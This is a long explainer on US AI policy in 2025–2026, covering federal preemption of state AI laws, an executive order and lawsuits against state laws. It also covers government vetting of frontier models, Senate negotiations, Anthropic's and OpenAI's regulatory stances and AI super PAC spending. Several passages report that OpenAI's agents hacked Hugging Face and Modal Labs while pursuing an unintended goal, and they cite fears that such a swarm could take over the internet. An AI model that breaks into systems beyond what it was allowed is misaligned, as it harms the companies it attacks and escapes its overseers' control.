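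In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with getting preemption removed from the bill. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which belongs to that coalition and benefits from its reputation. The committees probably mattered as much, since their members had little reason to risk a military bill over AI.

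### What an executive order can do

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, four days after the defense bill's text appeared. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) described it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules. That was its aim, but a president can't repeal a state law or forbid a state to enforce one. State law gives way only when it conflicts with the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress or regulations that Congress has authorized. An executive order mainly instructs the president's own officials. Three days before the signing, Governor DeSantis wrote that an order "doesn't/can't" preempt state laws but that Congress theoretically could, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order to Prevent States From Regulating AI*.

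Trump could make state AI laws expensive to keep. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge these laws. The task force could argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful, but it would have to convince a judge separately for each law. The commerce argument had become harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere.

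Trump also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose any federal broadband money left over after they had paid to build networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law while it received the money. Cruz had offered states much the same bargain in the moratorium, but he had asked Congress to approve it. Federal courts have generally required conditions on grants to come from Congress, and Trump's order applies the broadband penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

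The list also mattered for frontier laws. Once Commerce published it, the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws, so the possible standard was the order's most direct threat to what AI safety advocates had won. But the commission regulates communications, and Congress has never clearly given it authority over AI models. The list was due on March 11, 2026, but on April 24, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it only as something Commerce had been due to publish.

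Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the recommended law, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list.

States continued to regulate AI after the order. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and the Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill the following spring. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning six months earlier.

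### In court

According to LexBlog, the attorney general set up the task force in a memo on January 9, 2026, and its first visible action was a case in Colorado. The Justice Department did not mention the task force when it announced its part in the case, so it isn't certain which officials were behind the department's involvement.

xAI, Musk's AI company, had sued Colorado on April 9 over its law against algorithmic discrimination. The company argued that the law would make it abandon the pursuit of truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, in violation of the First Amendment. It also brought claims about interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The federal government joined on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it a right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, and Colorado did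 not object, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records.

The federal government argues that Colorado's law requires the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. A company that must avoid unintended disparities has to check its results by race and sex, then adjust its system until the disparities shrink. The government calls this "demographic calibration" and considers it unconstitutional. The Justice Department (2026) also objected that Colorado exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past injustice. Supporters of such laws reply that nobody can find a biased algorithm without comparing its effects on different groups. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has also allowed people to challenge employers' rules for their unequal effects.

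No judge has decided who is right. On April 27, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law or opening an investigation under it. The order lasts until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction, which xAI had not yet requested and doesn't have to request until Colorado finishes writing its regulations. It also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed that session.

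Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new law requires transparency and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little to decide.

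The administration can fairly say that the law it disliked most is gone, but it probably can't claim all the credit. Polis had doubted the law from the start, and EPIC reports that he publicly supported the ten-year moratorium. A Democratic governor who wanted to keep the law might have fought the suit.

Minnesota defended in court its ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. It found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favor but did not say whether xAI was likely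 to win the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

xAI had sued California too, over a law requiring companies to disclose their training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the government's help in Colorado might encourage other companies to sue. But Minnesota was an awkward place for the administration to intervene. Deepfakes were among the harms that Republican attorneys general had cited against preemption, and defending a company's right to offer such a tool is unlikely to win over a senator like Hawley.

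### Offers to Congress

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework in March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and an end to state laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, decide where companies may build data centers, and choose how their own police and schools use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

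The framework would have protected much of what the attorneys general and parents cared about while removing state rules on how companies build frontier models. This is close to the narrow moratorium that Transformer's writer had bet would pass in 2025. The constitutional argument for it is serious, since a model trained in one state can cause damage in all of them, and states have no intelligence agencies or diplomats. AI safety advocates mostly agree that the federal government would be a better regulator, but they object to giving up state rules before it has agreed to regulate.

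Blackburn wanted Washington to do more, as the testing program and the rules on children's chatbots in her draft show.

The most detailed offer came from the House, where Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had said in 2025 that Congress could not preempt something with nothing, and under this draft the government would in return require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

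According to a Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would override a California law that makes developers of any size summarize their training data, because Trahan and Obernolte wanted to reserve such duties for frontier developers. It would also override part of a California law that makes large AI companies watermark synthetic images, sound and video, and replace that requirement with voluntary federal standards. AI ethics advocates had been demanding mandatory watermarks since at least 2023.

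Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Institute for Law & AI, whose lawyers had criticized Blackburn's compromise in detail a year earlier, viewed the draft more favorably. Its lawyers called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework. They said Congress should not pass it in its current form, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

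That same month the White House offered federal laws on children's online safety and digital likenesses in exchange for preemption. This offer was aimed at the parents and musicians in the coalition, while Obernolte and Trahan's was aimed at people worried about frontier models. Neither offer had much for unions or campaigners against biased algorithms.

### The administration begins to vet models

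The Trump administration had meanwhile begun to supervise frontier models itself. In early June, Trump signed an order on AI security that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. He said he did not intend to require licenses. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the order and its aftermath.

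On June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may sell or send abroad. The models returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies don't have to apply for permission, as they would under a licensing law, but after June 12 every frontier developer knew what the government might do if it disliked a release.

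This was a sharp change for an administration that had opposed new duties on AI companies. Andreessen had feared that Biden's officials would take control of AI, but Trump's Commerce Department found that a law written for other purposes gave it the power to block a model.

AI safety advocates had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, but the way it happened worried some of them. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that "last week's Fable incident", an apparent reference to Anthropic's withdrawn models, showed the need to address national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". Secret supervision might prevent a disaster, but outsiders can't check whether officials are applying the same standard to every company or doing anything at all. In September a watchdog group sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto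 regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The turn was partial, and Trump's advisers described the government's role differently. On September 12, Sacks responded to a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's Amodei by telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that weekend that the administration was studying a kill switch, though he also wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, interpreted both men and Trump as wanting to leave safety to the companies, but the kill switch study suggests that the government may have been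 considering a role for itself.

Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws at the end of the month, saying "we don't need it" and arguing that existing laws were enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In early November his department created a second AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI. The task force is also the department's main link to the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The two positions are consistent because the administration was willing to use powers it already had, but did not want Congress to turn them into duties that would bind companies, courts and a future president.

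### The Senate talks

Congress had a new reason to act after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer. In July, members of both parties cited the break-in when they introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September.

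The bill with the best chance was still a draft being negotiated by Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would give frontier developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes these terms from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks.

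Cruz had spent the previous summer trying to free AI companies from state rules without replacing those rules with federal ones. Now he was helping to write a bill with the power that Newsom and Hochul had both refused to sign into law. He said it addressed catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which left out another danger that worries AI safety advocates, an AI system that escapes control on its own. The draft would still have given them more than any earlier preemption proposal.

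The senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar said any deal had to make companies work with government experts to verify and test their models. The senators also hadn't settled how much power the government would have. Cantwell, who had helped defeat Cruz's moratorium, raised concerns in public, and Gold (2026) predicted in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks would be difficult. Cruz had already canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to work on child safety first.

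Speaker Johnson was a larger obstacle. On September 13 he said on two television programs that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. He opposed a pause in development, warned about China, and wanted the heads of the AI companies to meet Trump. Governor Cox of Utah, a fellow Republican, also ruled out a pause that day, but he said that Washington needed "a much bigger role" and that he was embarrassed by Congress.

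Johnson did schedule a bill on data centers. The Ratepayer Protection Act had passed its House committee 52–0, according to Saunders. It would require regulators to consider making the largest new data centers pay the full cost of the power equipment built for them, but regulators could decline if they explained why. House Republicans could support the bill because it protects household electricity bills, does not address superintelligence and leaves the decision to the states.

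### Laws blocked and laws passed

Supporters of preemption had to offer more as time went on.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | What it offered in return | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moratorium, summer 2025 | No enforcement for ten years, later five | No federal rules | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | A halt to state rules on AI companies | Nothing, or narrow federal standards | Congress left it out |
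| White House framework, March 2026 | No state rules on AI development or "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" national standard | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No state rules on AI development for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Not enacted |
| White House trade, June 2026 | Preemption of state AI laws | Federal laws on children's online safety and digital likenesses | Not enacted |
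| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Preemption of state AI laws | A duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |

The coalition deserves some of the credit for this. If the moratorium had passed, companies would have had little reason to accept federal audits, and Cruz would have had no state laws to bargain over. But OpenAI's runaway agents probably did as much as any campaign to bring a duty of care into the Senate talks, and companies such as Anthropic were also asking for federal rules.

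At the federal level, the coalition has been much better at blocking laws than at passing them. It helped keep preemption out of two major bills, and none of the later preemption proposals became law. But it hasn't passed a law on frontier models, chatbots for children, automated decisions or workplace AI. The administration's vetting of models is the closest AI safety advocates have come to federal oversight since Trump repealed Biden's order. No act of Congress requires that vetting, so Trump could end it himself.

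The state laws that the coalition protected are also fairly modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, finds that the strictest state frontier bills failed and that the bills that passed mostly follow what companies already do. Blocking preemption kept open the chance to pass stronger laws later, which may matter more than the present laws.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep multiplying but thinks a federal standard is possible. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, so they can block a preemption bill without help from Hawley or Blackburn. Passing a law will be harder because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

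The reception of the Great American AI Act suggests that the coalition would struggle to agree on a federal standard even if Trump were willing to sign one. Obernolte and Trahan tried the obvious compromise, in which the federal government regulates how companies build AI and states regulate how people use it. The Institute for Law & AI wanted to improve it, while House Democrats rejected it outright. A federal minimum that lets states go further, like the minimum wage, would suit nearly every member of the coalition. But it would give AI companies new federal duties without relieving them of any state laws, so Republicans who want a single set of national rules would have little reason to vote for it.

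## Where do AI companies that ask for regulation fit?

Some AI companies are asking for a federal standard that would bind them, and Anthropic has asked most insistently. It trains some of the world's most capable AI models and pays for much of the campaign to regulate them. The tech right accuses it of using safety to hold back competitors, while many progressives don't want any AI company to help write the rules.

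### Anthropic's growing demands

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed licensing in 2023 and gave only tentative support to an amended SB 1047 a year later. It was firmer about the moratorium, which Amodei argued against in The New York Times in June 2025. He asked for a federal transparency standard instead, although Anthropic's trade group, TechNet, had suggested a narrower moratorium. Anthropic then supported three state laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

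By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough because "now the risks are clearly here". He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to require technical testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will sometimes give up business on principle, but it doesn't show whether the company would accept regulation.

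### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also said it was mainly responsible for the rush of state AI bills. Amodei replied a week later that many of Anthropic's customers were startups, so it had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

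Sacks's argument starts from the fixed costs of a safety law. Lawyers, audits and reports cost a company roughly the same whatever its size. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. That is 20 percent of revenue for a startup with $10 million in sales, but only 0.02 percent for a company with $10 billion. The large company can absorb the cost, while the startup may have to raise its prices, sell itself or close. Having fewer competitors may be worth more to the large company than it spent on compliance, so it would have a reason to lobby for the law even if the law made nobody safer.

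This works only if small companies bear compliance costs. The amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53, and both laws concern models that take enormous computing power to train. A typical startup, which builds products on someone else's model, has few or no obligations under either law. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce even complained that SB 53's revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models.

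A subtler version of the charge, that the laws favor Anthropic over some rivals, is still credible. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, acknowledged in a conversation published by Qureshi that many companies were already writing the safety plans that the new state laws require. The laws therefore require little new work from Anthropic and more from any large rival that had done less. This helps Anthropic, but it also helps anyone who fears that competition will lead companies to neglect safety, so it is poor evidence of bad faith.

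Anthropic's views on open models, which anyone can download and modify, give its critics more grounds for criticism. In the summer of 2026, it did not sign an industry letter defending open-source AI, according to Willison (2026). Amodei instead called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a competitor's outputs, though he said Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models. Distillation can copy both a model's dangerous abilities and the product Anthropic sells, so a crackdown would protect both the public and the company's revenue.

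Sacks exaggerated when he held Anthropic mainly responsible for the state bills. Legislators such as Wiener and Bores wrote the frontier laws, Encode sponsored two of them, and Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 weakened. But the company did matter. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not tried to advance such laws.

### OpenAI's divided stance

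OpenAI is harder to place because its leaders have supported both sides. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future. Yet the company has also asked California to toughen a law it once fought, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Stan thinks the company cares less about whether states or Congress make the rules than about "who holds the pen". This would explain why OpenAI asked for a purely voluntary federal framework in 2025 and mandatory federal rules a year later, while opposing state laws it had not helped shape.

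In 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was funding or directing its critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk was not behind Encode and that OpenAI had also demanded its private messages about SB 53, a state bill. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. But the messages about SB 53 have little obvious connection to the lawsuit, and the cost of answering a subpoena can discourage a small nonprofit from speaking out.

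Altman became more open to limits after July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its own model training. By then Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but disagreed about Washington's role.

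### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 within a week. Most signers were ordinary employees of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

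Employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company but said it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees asked for much less than the 2023 pause letter had, which made it easier for their bosses to join them.

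Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026). In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's runaway agents had shown how a group of models could pursue a goal nobody had intended. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

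He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction that day. The first and last statements came nine hours apart (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support because they were "legally challenging". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown by the largest AI companies would look a lot like the "OPEC of AI" that Andreessen had feared, unless the government set the terms and outsiders could check that the slowdown served safety.

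### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Many AI safety advocates disliked it. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which Anthropic had supported. It also would have made dangerous models hard to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explained that the Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

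Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge. The judge would give no special weight to the department's opinion and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. AI companies could also pay their own evaluators, who would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

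Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended parts of the draft bill in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the risk thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as great as halting a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit either state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the preemption language and welcomed discussion of the rest.

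His worry about abuse was understandable, because within a year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models. Hashim thought the company was now focused on protecting itself.

Sacks attacked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. The draft would have counted any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model. He thought some of its ideas might be reasonable for the true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is a better argument than the one he made about state laws. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year unless Congress raises it. A revenue test like SB 53's would solve most of the problem.

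### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined the law he now wanted. Frontier developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and could not pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that these rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

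Amodei also changed the company's emphasis on preemption. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions are much closer than the leaked draft to what unions and state legislators want. He still opposed a general pause, because he believes that AI's benefits are great, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian governments must not develop it first.

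Anthropic put a weaker version of the plan into practice. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a long delay because American companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors apparently did not expect these steps to cost the company much, although a single morning's price is weak evidence.

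Sacks, now co-chair of Trump's science and technology council, again called the plan "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but businesses making small custom models cannot. If Congress limits the law to companies at the frontier, as Amodei wants, most of those businesses will be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of safeguards, so exempting startups leaves some of the danger in place.

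According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, as he had said in September. Amodei wants both product liability and government approval.

### Can a frontier developer be an ally?

Critics on the left think Anthropic will support regulation only as long as it costs the company little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Shareholders may tolerate rules that make rivals copy Anthropic's existing practices. They would stand to lose much more from a rule that kept its best model off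 the market, and the leaked draft made such a rule hard to use.

AI safety advocates who work with Anthropic have practical reasons for doing so. The company largely funds the Public First network, and without its money the advocates would have little to spend against Leading the Future. When a frontier developer asks for audits and adopts some of its own proposals, other companies also have a harder time telling Congress that such rules are unworkable.

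Anthropic's money has not made these groups obedient. According to Leicht's *the flood*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan over her bill's preemption clause, even though the bill would have strengthened federal oversight. Anthropic's own draft contained a similar clause. Calvin publicly attacked that draft, and within days the company promised to revise it. At the end of the next month, Amodei called for a federal floor.

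Public First could hardly fund a campaign for Sanders's pause, because the pause would stop the main work of its largest donor, Anthropic. Advocates who want AI development to stop will therefore need to find money elsewhere.

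## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Super PACs that focus on AI spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections, over a third of it on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. The Public First network's candidate lost that primary, but the winner supported much the same AI laws, so the rival Leading the Future network also gained little. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most of the Republicans the two networks had backed in close races lost. Every candidate that two smaller AI populist committees attacked also lost, but nearly all of those candidates were Republicans, and the party did very badly that year.

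### Who paid

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Fairshake raises so much money that politicians fear it, then supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks a few unfriendly ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million, matching the gifts from Andreessen and from Horowitz. Fortune (2025) named other supporters, including Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

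By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The rest may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, or donors may have pledged it but not yet paid. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says violates federal disclosure rules.

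Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs Jobs and Democracy, the Public First arm that supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs Defending Our Values, the arm that supports Republicans. Anthropic gave its $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, while Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

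According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Yet Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026. Other donors may have supplied that money, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name them, so outsiders can't check. Even if it kept Anthropic's money separate, a large gift for other purposes would have freed other funds to spend on candidates.

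The AI populists started later and with much less money. Guardrails Alliance, backed by the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, both teachers' unions, had under $400,000 at the end of June. Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Both committees mostly attack candidates, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

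### How much they spent

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million in independent expenditures to the Federal Election Commission, according to Transformer. Independent expenditures are money spent for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement. Transformer attributes $27.9 million to "pro-innovation" committees and $44.4 million to "pro-safety" ones, and includes the AI populists in the second group. The writer Molly White, who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

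Most of the difference probably comes from the industry's side. Leading the Future had spent roughly $24 million by the New York primary in June, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and Stan reports that it spent about $10 million more on the general election. The sum, about $34 million, is about $6 million more than Transformer's total for all the pro-innovation committees. White also tracks Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates and that Transformer may classify differently. White's much larger figure of $250 million includes crypto super PACs.

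On either count, the committees that want stricter rules outspent those that want lighter rules, even though Leading the Future had raised far more. It finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

These sums were small compared with spending on the whole election. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent about $471 million, including more than $170 million in the last three weeks. Musk alone gave more than $400 million. AI money could still matter in a congressional primary, where fewer people vote and most of them may not know a candidate.

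### Alex Bores and the 12th District

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the Manhattan assemblymember who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. He was running to replace Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than six to one in the 12th District, so the June 23 Democratic primary would effectively choose Nadler's successor. The eight candidates included Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, and Micah Lasher, another assemblymember and a former Nadler aide.

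The network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Adam Kovacevich, the tech trade group leader, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted legislators to see that they would become targets if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show that it would protect those who did.

Estimates of what Public First spent on Bores range from roughly $13 million (NOTUS) to about $15 million (Stan). The lower figure is more likely, because Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, and subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million. Citation Needed's July total for Public First's support of all Democrats was only $15.6 million. Rogelberg reports $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs, which would include Public First's allies. Former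 mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, who had once worked for him. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, found in federal records that outside groups spent more than $39 million altogether.

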